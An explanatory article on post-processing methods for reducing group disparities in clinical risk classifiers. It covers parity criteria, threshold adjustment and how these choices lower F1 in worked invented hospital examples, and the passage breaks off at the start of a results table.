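# Post-processing bias mitigation in clinical classifiers and its cost in F1 score

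## Risk scores, thresholds and the measures of accuracy and parity

Post-processing bias mitigation is a family of methods for narrowing the gaps between groups of people in a trained model's results. The methods leave the model unchanged and adjust its scores, the thresholds that turn scores into decisions, or the decisions themselves. In medicine they apply to clinical classifiers, which estimate a patient's risk of a disease or event and sort patients into those who need attention and those who do not. Such models sometimes miss more sick patients in one group than in another, or flag one group more often. Post-processing can narrow these differences, but it usually reduces accuracy. Researchers often report the loss as a fall in the F1 score, which measures how well a model finds the patients who have a condition without raising too many false alarms. Judging whether a fall is large,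 and what caused it, requires several measures that have similar names and can move in opposite directions.

### From a score to a decision

A clinical classifier usually estimates, as a number between 0 and 1, the probability that a patient has a condition or will have an outcome within some period. Some tools use points instead. LACE, a score for the risk of hospital readmission, adds up points for length of stay, acuity of the admission, other illnesses and recent emergency visits. With either kind of score, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score at or above which the hospital treats a patient as positive and acts, for example with a phone call after discharge or a referral. Hospitals typically treat patients with a LACE score above 10 as high risk, but *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes the evidence for that cut-off as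 mixed.

Once a threshold is set, every patient falls into one of four categories, and the confusion matrix is the table of the four counts. The example below uses invented counts for 1,000 patients in two groups of equal size.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the condition, flagged (true positives, TP) | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Have the condition, not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 18 | 22 | 40 |
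| Do not have it, flagged (false positives, FP) | 44 | 46 | 90 |
| Do not have it, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 396 | 414 | 810 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 patients, 100 have the condition, so the prevalence, or base rate, is 10%. Most clinical tasks have a similarly rare positive outcome, which is known as class imbalance. The model flags 150 patients, a selection rate of 15%. It catches 60 of the 100 who have the condition, a true positive rate (TPR) of 60%, which clinicians call sensitivity and machine-learning researchers call recall. It also flags 90 of the 900 who do not have the condition, a false positive rate (FPR) of 10%. Precision, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is 60 out of 150, or 40%. Precision is poor despite the low false positive rate because so many more patients lack the condition than have it that 10% of the first group outnumbers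 60% of the second.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

and here as 120 / 250 = 0.48. True negatives do not appear in the formula. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, counts them in full and comes to 87%, which sounds good until one notices that a model that flagged nobody would reach 90%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, 75% here. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the positive and the negative class. The negative class has 810 right answers and an F1 of 0.93, so macro F1 is 0.70. Two papers could report 0.48 and 0.70 for the same model at the same threshold and both be right.

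Each of these values applies to a single threshold. Lowering the threshold identifies more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. The area under the curve, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Because AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked, changing a threshold does not affect it, so it cannot show how much performance is lost by the change.

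In a calibrated model, about 10% of the patients with a 10% score have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, for instance if all its scores are double the true risks.

Net benefit puts a price on false alarms. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, give it as

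net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

where specificity is the true negative rate and w is the odds at the threshold. A threshold of 20% has odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter. A hospital that uses it is in effect counting four needless alarms as the equal of one sick patient found. The 90 false alarms in the table then cancel 22.5 of the 60 true positives, which leaves a net benefit of 0.0375, or 37.5 per 1,000 patients. Matos and colleagues think net benefit within subgroups particularly relevant to clinical models. They advise against comparing F1 between groups, because F1 is not a proper measure: a model with wrong risk estimates can get a better value than a model with right ones. Many studies of post-processing report F1 all the same.

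### Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds

Parity means that some rate is equal across groups, and definitions of parity differ in which rate they use. In the notation here, Y = 1 means that the patient has the condition, Ŷ = 1 means that the model flags the patient, and G is the patient's group.

Demographic parity is equality of selection rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 2)

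Demographic parity requires a hospital to flag the same share of each group, however common the condition is in each. The model in the table flags 17.2% of group 1 and 12.8% of group 2, a gap of 4.4 percentage points. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity, raises two objections to demographic parity. First, a perfect model can fail it. In the table's example, a perfect model would flag only the patients who have the condition, who make up 12% of group 1 and 8% of group 2. Second, a model can pass by flagging the right patients in one group and the wrong patients in the other, as long as the percentages match.

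The case for demographic parity is strongest where the recorded outcomes are unreliable. If one group sees doctors less often, its records will show less disease than its members have, and error counts based on those records will be wrong too. Demographic parity compares selection rates, and Matos and colleagues see a use for these because they can be calculated without outcome labels.

Equal opportunity compares only the patients who have the condition:

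Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 2, Y = 1)

Under this criterion, the hospital has to find the same share of sick patients in each group. The model in the table finds 42 of 60 in group 1 (70%) and 18 of 40 in group 2 (45%). False alarms do not affect whether the criterion is met. In the lending example that Hardt and colleagues use, Y = 1 means repaying a loan, and people who would repay should have an equal chance of getting one. In a hospital, Y = 1 usually means illness, so the criterion carries over best when a flag leads to help that unflagged sick patients do not get.

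Equalized odds extends the condition to the healthy:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 2, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Equalized odds requires a classifier to detect the same share of sick patients and raise false alarms about the same share of healthy patients in both groups. The model in the table meets the second requirement, with 44 false alarms among 440 healthy patients in one group and 46 among 460 in the other (10% in each), but not the first. A perfect model meets both requirements, whatever the prevalence in each group.

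Matos and colleagues advise against equalized odds as a single metric because it merges two rates and becomes hard to interpret. For example, the "average odds difference" in AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, averages the differences between groups in true and false positive rates with their signs. If the model caught 25 percentage points fewer of one group's sick patients and wrongly flagged 25 points more of its healthy ones, the average would be zero even though that group would be worse off on both counts.

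### Changing decisions after training

A developer who wants one of these parities can reweight the training data or build a fairness constraint into the training, but most hospitals can do neither. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, a US government report of September 2025 found that 80% of hospitals used predictive models from the vendor of their electronic record system. A hospital can seldom retrain such a model, but it sees the scores and decides how to use them. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* treats post-processing as the suitable choice when the model is fixed.

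Clinical researchers were slow to adopt these methods. In *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies published before December 2022. Seven recalibrated the model's output and one used calibrated equalized odds. None of the 35 took place in a live clinical setting.

The simplest method is to give each group its own threshold. The hospital collects a sample of past patients whose model scores, groups and outcomes are on record. For each group, it calculates the rate it wants to equalize, such as the true positive rate, at every possible threshold. It then chooses one value of that rate for all groups, finds the threshold that produces it in each group, and uses those thresholds for future patients.

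A hospital can equalize sensitivity between groups in more than one way. In the table, it could lower the threshold for group 2 until the model catches 28 of that group's 40 sick patients, matching group 1's 70%. The model would then also flag more healthy patients in group 2, which is how parity comes to lower precision and F1. The hospital could instead raise the threshold for group 1 until the model catches only 27 of that group's 60 sick patients, matching group 2's 45%. This is called levelling down, because it achieves parity by making results worse for group 1 and no better for group 2. Both options satisfy equal opportunity, so the choice between them depends on the second criterion the hospital optimizes.

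Hardt and colleagues show that one fixed threshold per group is enough for equal opportunity when the ROC curves are continuous. ROC curves from real samples move in steps, so matching true positive rates exactly usually requires some randomness. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, includes an example on hospital readmissions among patients with diabetes. To equalize the true positive rates of men and women, it randomly applies a threshold of 0.110 to women about 63% of the time and 0.096 otherwise. A woman whose score lies between the two therefore has about a 37% chance of being flagged. The threshold for men is almost always 0.104.

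Equalized odds is harder because the groups have to match on both true positive rate and false positive rate. Each threshold corresponds to one point on a group's ROC curve, and both groups have to end up at the same point. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) points out that if the curves meet only at the two corners of the plot, single thresholds can satisfy equalized odds only there, where the model flags everybody or nobody.

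Hardt and colleagues get around this problem by randomizing between thresholds. Suppose one threshold gives a group a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 40%, and a lower one gives it 15% and 70%. If the hospital applies each threshold to a random half of the group, the group's rates will average 10% and 55%. Such mixtures can reach every point between the group's ROC curve and the diagonal, which represents random guessing. The reachable region differs between groups, so the method considers only the points that every group can reach and picks the one with the lowest expected loss.

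The hospital never flags a patient who scores below the lower of their group's two thresholds, always flags one who scores above the upper, and flags those in between at random with a set probability. The upper edge of the overlap follows whichever group's curve is lowest, so the other groups can do no better than the worst-served one. In Fairlearn's readmission example, which equalizes odds across racial groups, the curve for Asian patients lies above the rest. To equalize the odds, the program ignores an Asian patient's score 44.5% of the time and instead flags the patient with a probability of 51.1%. It ignores a white patient's score 7% of the time. Fairlearn's developers describe this as levelling down and urge users to consider whether such a rule is acceptable at all.

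A cruder version works when only the yes-or-no output is available. For each combination of group and original output, a linear program finds the probability of a final flag, which makes four probabilities when there are two groups. IBM's published code for AIF360 (2018) works this way. Hardt and colleagues expect better results from the full score, which can contain more information than a yes or no.

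They also give a reason to think that post-processing need not be worse than addressing bias during training. If the score is the best possible estimate of risk, no classifier that satisfies equalized odds, however it was trained, has a lower expected loss than the best such classifier that uses only the score and the patient's group. If the score is imperfect, the extra loss is at most proportional to the score's distance from the ideal one. The guarantee is weaker for a hospital using a vendor's score, which may be far from ideal. It also doesn't cover F1, which is a ratio of counts rather than a loss that assigns a fixed weight to each kind of error.

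Kamiran, Karim and Zhang introduced reject option classification in 2012, assuming that most of the harm from bias occurs in borderline cases. Their method changes decisions only inside a band around the threshold, where members of the disadvantaged group get the favourable decision and members of the advantaged group get the unfavourable one. *Post-processing Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives a toy example with ten people and a band from 0.3 to 0.7. Before the change, the model selects all six citizens and one of four non-citizens; afterwards it selects four citizens and three non-citizens. Three of the four people in the band end up with the wrong decision.

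In AIF360's code, the method is a special case of group-specific thresholds. If t is the shared threshold and m is half the width of the band, members of the disadvantaged group get the favourable decision if they score above t − m, and members of the advantaged group if they score above t + m. By default, the program tries 100 values of t with 50 values of m each. Among the combinations that keep the parity gap within 5 percentage points, it selects the one with the highest balanced accuracy. Because the program chooses a new t, the threshold for all patients can move far from the hospital's original one, and some of any change in F1 will come from that shift.

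Calibrated equalized odds takes risk scores as input and tries to keep them calibrated within each group. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a method that does this can equalize only one error rate, or one weighted combination of the false positive and false negative rates, because no imperfect model can be calibrated and satisfy equalized odds when prevalence differs between groups. In AIF360 the user chooses whether to equalize the false positive rate, the false negative rate or a weighted combination.

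Pleiss and colleagues measure errors on the scores directly. Their generalized false negative rate is the average of one minus the score among patients who have the condition. Suppose that the sick patients in group 1 have an average score of 0.52 and those in group 2 an average of 0.42, so that the rates are 0.48 and 0.58. Group 1 is better served, and the method makes it worse. For a random share α of group 1 it replaces the patient's own score with the prevalence in the group, 12%. If it did this to everyone in the group, the rate would be 0.88. To lift 0.48 to 0.58 it needs

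α = (0.58 − 0.48) / (0.88 − 0.48) = 0.25

A quarter of group 1 therefore gets a score of 12% regardless of symptoms or history. If the hospital's threshold is 20%, it flags none of them.

Pleiss and colleagues find this hard to accept, especially in health care. They also prove that no other method can do better while keeping calibration and the equal rate, so their objection applies to any algorithm that pursues both goals. The method did little harm in one of their three experiments, which used data on 906 adults to predict heart disease in middle-aged people and in seniors. A missed case was weighted three times as heavily as a false alarm, and the two groups' weighted error rates were close to equal before any adjustment. The method could not work on criminal recidivism data, because the better-served group would have needed scores worse than assigning everyone in it the group's base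 rate.

### What the methods need and what Fairlearn lets users choose

All of these methods need the protected attribute, such as race or sex, both for fitting and for every new patient, because the rule depends on the group. A hospital cannot apply the rule to patients whose records lack this attribute. Fairlearn's developers caution that separate rules for separate groups might count as disparate treatment under US anti-discrimination law or as direct discrimination under EU law.

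The methods also need labelled data, meaning past patients with known outcomes, to fit the thresholds or probabilities. Once these are fitted, applying them takes only the score and the group. Demographic parity is a partial exception, since selection rates can be compared without knowing who was sick, but choosing the most accurate rule that achieves it still takes labels. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside and assume that the rates are known, which is a strong assumption for a hospital's sample. Group 2 in the table has 500 patients and only 40 with the condition, so classifying one of those 40 differently changes its true positive rate by 2.5 percentage points. Thresholds that equalize the rates exactly in the sample may not do so for next year's patients.

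Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer implements the procedure of Hardt and colleagues, and the user makes two main choices. The first is a constraint, which can be demographic parity, equalized odds, or equality of any one of the true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative rates. Equality of true positive rates is also called equal opportunity. The second is an objective to maximize subject to that constraint. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are available with every constraint, while the selection rate, true positive rate and true negative rate are available with all except equalized odds. The defaults are demographic parity and accuracy. Since version 0.13.0 the user can also set a tolerance for a small remaining gap, except with equalized odds, where the tool always tries to match the rates exactly.

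When the condition is rare, the choice of objective matters as much as the choice of constraint. For a calibrated score and a single threshold, accuracy is highest at a threshold of 0.5, while balanced accuracy is highest at a threshold equal to the prevalence. At a prevalence of 10%, these thresholds flag very different numbers of patients, because few score above 0.5 and many score above 0.1. The thresholds near 0.10 in the readmission example came from optimizing balanced accuracy. Neither threshold maximizes F1 in general, and Fairlearn does not offer F1 as an objective, so a hospital that judges its model by F1 has to optimize another objective and then measure the resulting F1.

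## A worked example of why equal error rates can lower F1

How far the extra false alarms that come with parity lower F1 depends on how rare the condition is. Write p for prevalence, T for the true positive rate and F for the false positive rate. True positives then make up a share pT of all patients, false positives (1 − p)F and false negatives p(1 − T), so the formula for F1 becomes

F1 = 2pT / (pT + (1 − p)F + p)

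Dividing top and bottom by p gives a version equivalent to one in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024):

F1 = 2T / (1 + T + F × (1 − p)/p)

The formula for F1 multiplies the false positive rate by (1 − p)/p, the number of healthy patients for every ill one, where p is the prevalence. Suppose a model catches 60% of ill patients and its false positive rate rises from 0.05 to 0.10. At a prevalence of 5%, there are 19 healthy patients for every ill one, and F1 drops from 0.47 to 0.34. At a prevalence of 50%, there is only one healthy patient for every ill one, and F1 drops from 0.73 to 0.71.

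*Never mind the metrics* (2022) shows the same dependence geometrically. On a ROC plot, points with the same F1 lie on a straight line, which gets steeper as prevalence falls. When 9% of patients are ill, keeping F1 at 0.50 requires about 3.4 more percentage points of true positive rate for each point added to the false positive rate. At a prevalence of 50%, it requires a third of a point.

### One threshold for two groups

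The hospital and figures in this example are invented. Group A has 8,000 patients, of whom 800 (10%) are ill. Group B has 2,000, of whom 100 (5%) are ill. The hospital applies the same threshold to both groups. The model has a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.05 in group A, and rates of 0.40 and 0.02 in group B.

Such a gap can arise even when the score has no fault. If the score is calibrated and group B has less disease, its patients have lower scores on average, so fewer of them, ill or healthy, clear the threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a computed example with prevalences of 50% and 30%, in which the error rates differ even though the underlying signal separates ill from healthy patients equally well in both groups.

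The table sets the single threshold beside four ways of equalizing error rates, and adds a last row with no parity requirement for comparison.

| Rule | Group A (TPR, FPR) | Group B (TPR, FPR) | Ill patients flagged | False alarms | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everybody | 0.60, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.02 | 520 | 398 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Option 1: equal opportunity, by lowering B's threshold | 0.60, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.08 | 540 | 512 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
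| Option 2: equalized odds, by also randomizing some of A's decisions | 0.60, 0.08 | 0.60, 0.08 | 540 | 728 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Option 3: equalized odds, by raising A's threshold | 0.40, 0.02 | 0.40, 0.02 | 360 | 182 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Option 4: equalized odds with a balanced-accuracy objective | 0.85, 0.25 | 0.85, 0.25 | 765 | 2,275 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Balanced-accuracy objective, no parity | 0.88, 0.25 | 0.85, 0.25 | 789 | 2,275 | 0.40 | 0.81 |

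In **Option 1**, the hospital leaves group A alone and lowers group B's threshold until the model catches 60 of the 100 ill patients there instead of 40. This flags 134 more people, 114 of them healthy. Overall F1 falls only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.55, because group B is small. Within group B, F1 falls from 0.45 to 0.38 because the share of flagged patients who are ill drops from 51% to 28%. A study that reported only F1 by group would count this as harm, even though the model now finds more ill patients in the group the change was meant to help. Whether it is harm depends on what a false alarm does to a patient.

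Equalized odds is more expensive here. The lowest false positive rate at which the model can catch 60% of group B's ill patients is 0.08, and group A has to match it. **Option 2** does so by making some of group A's decisions at random. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, give a formula for the share of patients whose own result the program has to ignore. With FNR for the false negative rate, 1 − TPR, it is

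share = (target FPR + target FNR − original FPR − original FNR) / (1 − original FPR − original FNR)

The program ignores the scores of about 5.5% of group A (0.03 / 0.55), or some 436 patients, and flags each of them with a probability of 60%. Group A ends up with 216 more false alarms and the same number of ill patients flagged as before, though not all the same patients. Nobody in group B benefits. Overall F1 falls to 0.50.

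**Option 3** reaches equalized odds by levelling down. The hospital raises group A's threshold until the model catches only 40% of its ill patients, as it does in group B. As a result, 160 of the 800 ill patients in group A are no longer flagged. F1 is again 0.50. Accuracy rises from 92.2% to 92.8% because the higher threshold removes more false alarms than it adds missed patients.

Options 2 and 3 therefore look identical by F1 score, yet option 2 finds 540 ill patients and option 3 finds 360. From option 3 to option 2, the true positive rate rises by 20 percentage points and the false positive rate by 6, a ratio of 3.3, which is almost the 3.4 that keeps F1 constant at this prevalence. (A point in between might have a slightly higher F1 than either.) Sumpter (2023), in *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*, cites Hand and Christen's observation that F1 is a weighted average of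 precision and recall in which the weights depend on the classifier instead of on the problem. Recall has a weight of 42% under option 2 and 62% under option 3 because the weight depends on how many patients the model flags, which few hospitals would use to decide how much they care about missed patients.

A hospital can use net benefit to choose between options 2 and 3. Option 2 finds 180 more ill patients than option 3 but raises 546 more false alarms, about three for each extra patient found. A hospital that would accept more than three false alarms to find one more ill patient should prefer option 2, and one that would accept fewer should prefer option 3. This comparison leaves aside whether the hospital is willing to flag people at random.

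**Option 4** shows how optimizing balanced accuracy can lower F1. The best threshold for balanced accuracy is the prevalence. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) reports that this threshold moved with the share of positives, which ranged from 5% to 50%, in an experiment with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data. In the invented hospital, where the prevalence is about 9%, using it as the threshold produces 2,275 false alarms, and F1 drops to 0.39 even though balanced accuracy improves from 0.77 to 0.80.

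Equalized odds accounts for only 0.010 of that 0.184 drop in F1, about a twentieth, and the change of objective accounts for the other 0.174. With the same objective and no parity constraint, group A's true positive rate is 0.88 instead of 0.85, and F1 is 0.40. Real evaluations also mix the two effects. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), a program with this objective under equalized odds lowered accuracy for the worst-served subgroup by 13.3 percentage points but balanced accuracy by only 3.2 points.

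### The threshold that maximizes F1

Flagging more patients raises F1 only if the share of ill people among the newly flagged exceeds half the current F1. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of flagged patients plus the number of ill patients. If the hospital flags n more patients and a of them are ill, the numerator grows by 2a and the denominator by n, so F1 rises only if 2a/n is larger than the current F1. Option 1 flagged 134 more patients, of whom 15% were ill. Half the current F1 of 0.57 is 29%, so F1 had to fall.

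Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, turned this into an exact result. For calibrated scores, the rule with the highest F1 flags a patient if and only if

score ≥ F1* / 2

where F1* is the best F1 that any threshold can reach. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the best threshold is never above 0.5. If 0.57 is the best the invented hospital can do, its threshold should be 0.29.

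The rule does not depend on group membership, because a patient with a 20% risk adds the same expected amount to the numerator and denominator of F1 in either group. When scores are calibrated in both groups, a single threshold therefore maximizes F1. If the hospital already uses that threshold, a parity method that gives the groups different thresholds, or replaces scores with random draws, cannot raise F1 and may lower it.

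That does not make the common threshold right for patients. A threshold of 0.29 has odds of 0.4, so the hospital is treating two and a half false alarms as equal to finding one ill patient. Nobody at the hospital chose that ratio. It results from the model's performance, and a weaker model whose best F1 was 0.40 would have a threshold of 0.20 and a ratio of four false alarms to one patient found. If the hospital states in advance how it weighs false alarms against missed patients, the best threshold follows from those weights and does not depend on how the scores are distributed. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) sets out this result, adapting an earlier theorem. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) works through a case in which a correct positive decision is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −0.5. If parity is not a goal, the decision-maker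 should then act at probabilities above one third in every group.

The F1 rule also makes one patient's flag depend on the other patients. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a case with a probability of 0.1 counts as positive if it has the highest probability in its batch. If the same case is among many others that all have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3, so the threshold is half that, about 1/3, and the case is negative. A person with the same risk could therefore be flagged at one hospital and not at another. Lipton and colleagues also prove that flagging everyone maximizes F1 when a model gives everyone the same score. In the invented hospital, that would yield an F1 of 0.17, which is a more sensible baseline than zero for judging the values in the table.

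### Starting points from which parity raises F1

The argument that parity lowers F1 depends on the hospital starting at the best common threshold, and many hospitals do not. Software often flags patients at a default threshold of 0.5, which is usually far too high for a rare condition.

Suppose the invented hospital had used the default threshold of 0.5 for both groups. Group A would have, say, a true positive rate of 0.40 and a false positive rate of 0.02, and group B 0.25 and 0.01. The model would flag 345 ill patients and raise 163 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.49. If a parity program then lowered both thresholds until each group had a true positive rate of 0.60, the result would be option 1, with an F1 of 0.55. That is 0.06 higher than at the default threshold but 0.02 lower than at the best common threshold. Moving from the default to the best common threshold would raise F1 by 0.08,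 and equal opportunity loses about a quarter of that gain.

A default threshold can give a lower F1 than a tuned one. In *Balancing the Scales*, a study of class imbalance that did not deal with parity, Abdelhamid and Desai (2024) trained 15 kinds of model on 30 datasets in which the rare class made up between 1% and 15% of cases. Choosing the threshold that gave the best F1 on a validation sample, instead of using a fixed threshold of 0.5, raised the mean F1 from 0.556 to 0.617. Precision fell and recall rose. The gain of 0.06 is about the size of many F1 differences that a reader might attribute to a fairness method, so a comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how the original threshold was set.

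Parity can also raise F1 when the same score means different risks in different groups. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that some threshold on a score achieves the best possible F-measure, the family of metrics that includes F1, as long as the score ranks people by true risk. A score can do this within each group but fail across groups. Suppose the model reports only half the true risk for group B. At a threshold of 0.29, a group B patient with a 40% risk scores 0.20 and goes unflagged, while a group A patient with a 30% risk is flagged. Halving group B's threshold corrects for the error in the scores, which narrows the gap in true positive rates and raises F1. The F1 argument against separate thresholds therefore depends on calibration within each group, which a hospital should check first.

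### How large the loss should be in theory

Most of the theoretical work measures performance by accuracy or by fixed penalties for each type of error, because F1 is hard to analyze mathematically. The results still apply to F1 to a fair extent. The rule with the best F1 at a given level of parity is also the best rule for a hospital that gives false alarms the weight F1 implies, so theorems that hold for any weight apply to it.

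Wilms and Heitz prove that, across the whole range of possible compromises between performance and parity, the best ones always consist of a separate threshold for each group, applied to the true probabilities. The limit on what is achievable depends on the population, the costs and the fairness measure, not on the technique, much as Hardt and colleagues found for equalized odds when the score is ideal. The theorem covers parities that compare one rate, such as demographic parity and equal opportunity, but not equalized odds, which compares two rates and which the invented hospital could meet only by using randomness.

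The loss in F1 depends heavily on how much of the gap the hospital closes. Suppose that group B's threshold can also be set to give a true positive rate of 0.50 and a false positive rate of 0.04, which closes half the original gap of 20 points. The hospital then flags 530 ill patients with 436 false alarms, and F1 is 0.568, a loss of 0.004. Closing the second half lowers F1 by a further 0.015, almost four times as much. This is because the first patients flagged below the old threshold have risks close to 29% and barely affect F1, while later ones have much lower risks and are more likely to be false alarms.

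Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) give the exact calculation for accuracy in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*. When a hospital relaxes exact parity to allow some gap, the accuracy it recovers is the sum of |2η − 1| over the patients whose decisions change, divided by the total number of patients, where η is a patient's true probability of being ill. A patient with a 50% risk contributes nothing, since either decision is equally likely to be right, and one with a 10% risk contributes 0.8. For F1, the corresponding weight is roughly |2η − F1|. Sakata and Fukuchi conclude that a small relaxation recovers the most accuracy when many people have scores close to the threshold that exact parity requires. If the original gap is already within the tolerance, the method they build on leaves the thresholds unchanged and loses no accuracy. Their analysis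 centres on demographic parity, and they leave equalized odds for future work.

The choice of parity measure can matter more than the tolerance. In the invented hospital equal opportunity costs 0.02 of F1 and equalized odds costs 0.07. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, list the measure of fairness, the tolerance and the distribution of the data as the three things on which the size of the trade-off depends. They also write out the thresholds that lose the least accuracy. For equal opportunity, with group A as the better-served group, these are

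threshold for A = 1 / (2 − λ/π_A) and threshold for B = 1 / (2 + λ/π_B)

where π_A and π_B are the shares of all patients who are ill and belong to each group, and λ sets how strongly the rule pushes towards parity. With λ at zero both thresholds are 0.5. In the invented hospital π_A is 0.08 and π_B is 0.01, so a λ of 0.01 raises group A's threshold to 0.53 and lowers group B's to 0.33. The cheapest route to parity makes things slightly worse for the larger group and much better for the smaller one. Raising only group A's threshold, as in option 3, is a long way from this.

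Jiang and Dobriban measured how the loss in accuracy grows with the number of parity conditions, using COMPAS, a dataset on criminal recidivism, and ACSIncome, a dataset on incomes in the United States. An existing post-processing method targeting either demographic parity or equalized odds alone reduced accuracy by only 0.01, from 0.68 to 0.67 on COMPAS and from 0.79 to 0.78 on ACSIncome. It did not always achieve full parity. On COMPAS, the equalized-odds version left gaps of 10 points in selection rates and 9 in true positive rates, down from 28 and 27. Jiang and Dobriban then required selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and precision all to match between groups to within 5 points. Accuracy fell to 0.61 on COMPAS and 0.69 on ACSIncome. An idealized method with access to the test outcomes reached only 0.62 and 0.69, so nearly all of that loss came from the requirements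 themselves. The positive outcome is far more common in these datasets than in most clinical ones, and where few patients are ill, a fall of 0.01 in accuracy could accompany a much larger fall in F1.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarizes a 2018 result of Corbett-Davies and Goel, who found that a parity constraint reduces accuracy only a little when the protected attribute adds little to what the other features already predict, and a lot when it adds much. It also cites Rodolfa and colleagues, who in 2021 found that the loss from post-processing was usually small in criminal justice, education and housing programmes. For many clinical conditions the loss is large, because age and sex are strong predictors of disease and are also among the attributes hospitals use to compare groups.

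All of these results assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. According to Valdrighi and colleagues, some researchers attribute the trade-off to real differences between groups, while others attribute it to labels that are biased against the disadvantaged group. Underdiagnosis in one group would produce such labels in a hospital's records. Suppose that 30 of the group B patients recorded as healthy are ill and undiagnosed, and that the single threshold flags 5 of them while option 1 flags 20. With their labels corrected, F1 is 0.568 under the single threshold and 0.565 under option 1. In this case, the missing diagnoses caused almost all of the 0.02 loss that the hospital measured against its own records.

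## Seven adjustment methods tested on four medical datasets

In theory, the F1 lost by enforcing parity between groups depends on how rare the condition is, which kind of parity the hospital wants and which threshold it starts from. Dang, Campello and colleagues measured this loss on real data in *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare* (2025), probably the broadest test of post-processing methods in healthcare so far. They trained logistic regression, XGBoost (which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees) and deep neural network models, applied seven post-processing methods to each, and compared F1, balanced accuracy and the gaps between groups before and after.

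Dang and colleagues used eight datasets, four of them medical. The medical datasets are diabetes indicators from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, heart disease records, data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, and data from the UK Biobank, a large research cohort, used to predict depression. The other four, on income, credit, criminal recidivism and bank marketing, are standard in fairness research. Pairing each dataset with each of its protected attributes gives 17 pairs, ten of them medical. Dang and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into five parts and testing on each part a model trained on the other four.

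They measured the equal opportunity gap, which is the gap in true positive rates, and an equalized odds gap, which averages the absolute gaps in true and false positive rates. Using absolute values prevents opposite gaps from canceling out, as they can in AIF360's average odds difference. The average gives a percentage point of false positive rate the same weight as a percentage point of true positive rate, although at a prevalence of 4% the former concerns 24 times as many people.

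### Sensitivity-guided thresholds

One of the seven methods, thresholds guided by sensitivity (the true positive rate), is the research group's own. Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*. The program calculates the model's sensitivity over everyone in the training data. For each disadvantaged group, it then looks for the threshold at which the group's sensitivity equals the overall figure. Everyone else keeps the usual threshold, which is 0.5 unless the user changes it.

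In the earlier invented example of 1,000 patients, the model caught 70% of ill patients in group 1, 45% in group 2 and 60% overall. The method would leave group 1's threshold alone and lower group 2's until the model caught 24 of that group's 40 ill patients, or 60%. The gap between the groups would shrink from 25 points to 10 but would not close, because the method raises group 2 only to the overall rate, not to group 1's.

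In the UK Biobank, the disadvantaged group is men. Of 461,033 participants without depression at the start, 18,112 (3.9%) later developed it. Women have a higher rate of depression, and the 2024 logistic regression's sensitivity was 11 percentage points higher for women than for men. Lowering the threshold for men identifies more of those who will become depressed but also produces more false alarms. The project's clinicians accepted this for screening in primary care because they reasoned that a doctor can correct a false alarm, while a missed patient may get no treatment.

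The 2024 study compared sensitivity-guided thresholds with only one other post-processing method, calibrated equalized odds, and with three methods that change the training data. Sensitivity-guided thresholds came first in 18 of 32 scenarios, and calibrated equalized odds came first in one. The 2025 study added five competing methods, but the group had already tried its own method on one of the four medical datasets, the UK Biobank data.

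### F1 fell under all seven methods

Averaged over the real datasets, F1 fell under every method. Balanced accuracy usually fell too, apart from a negligible rise under reject option classification.

| Method | What it does | Loss of F1 and balanced accuracy | Effect on the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
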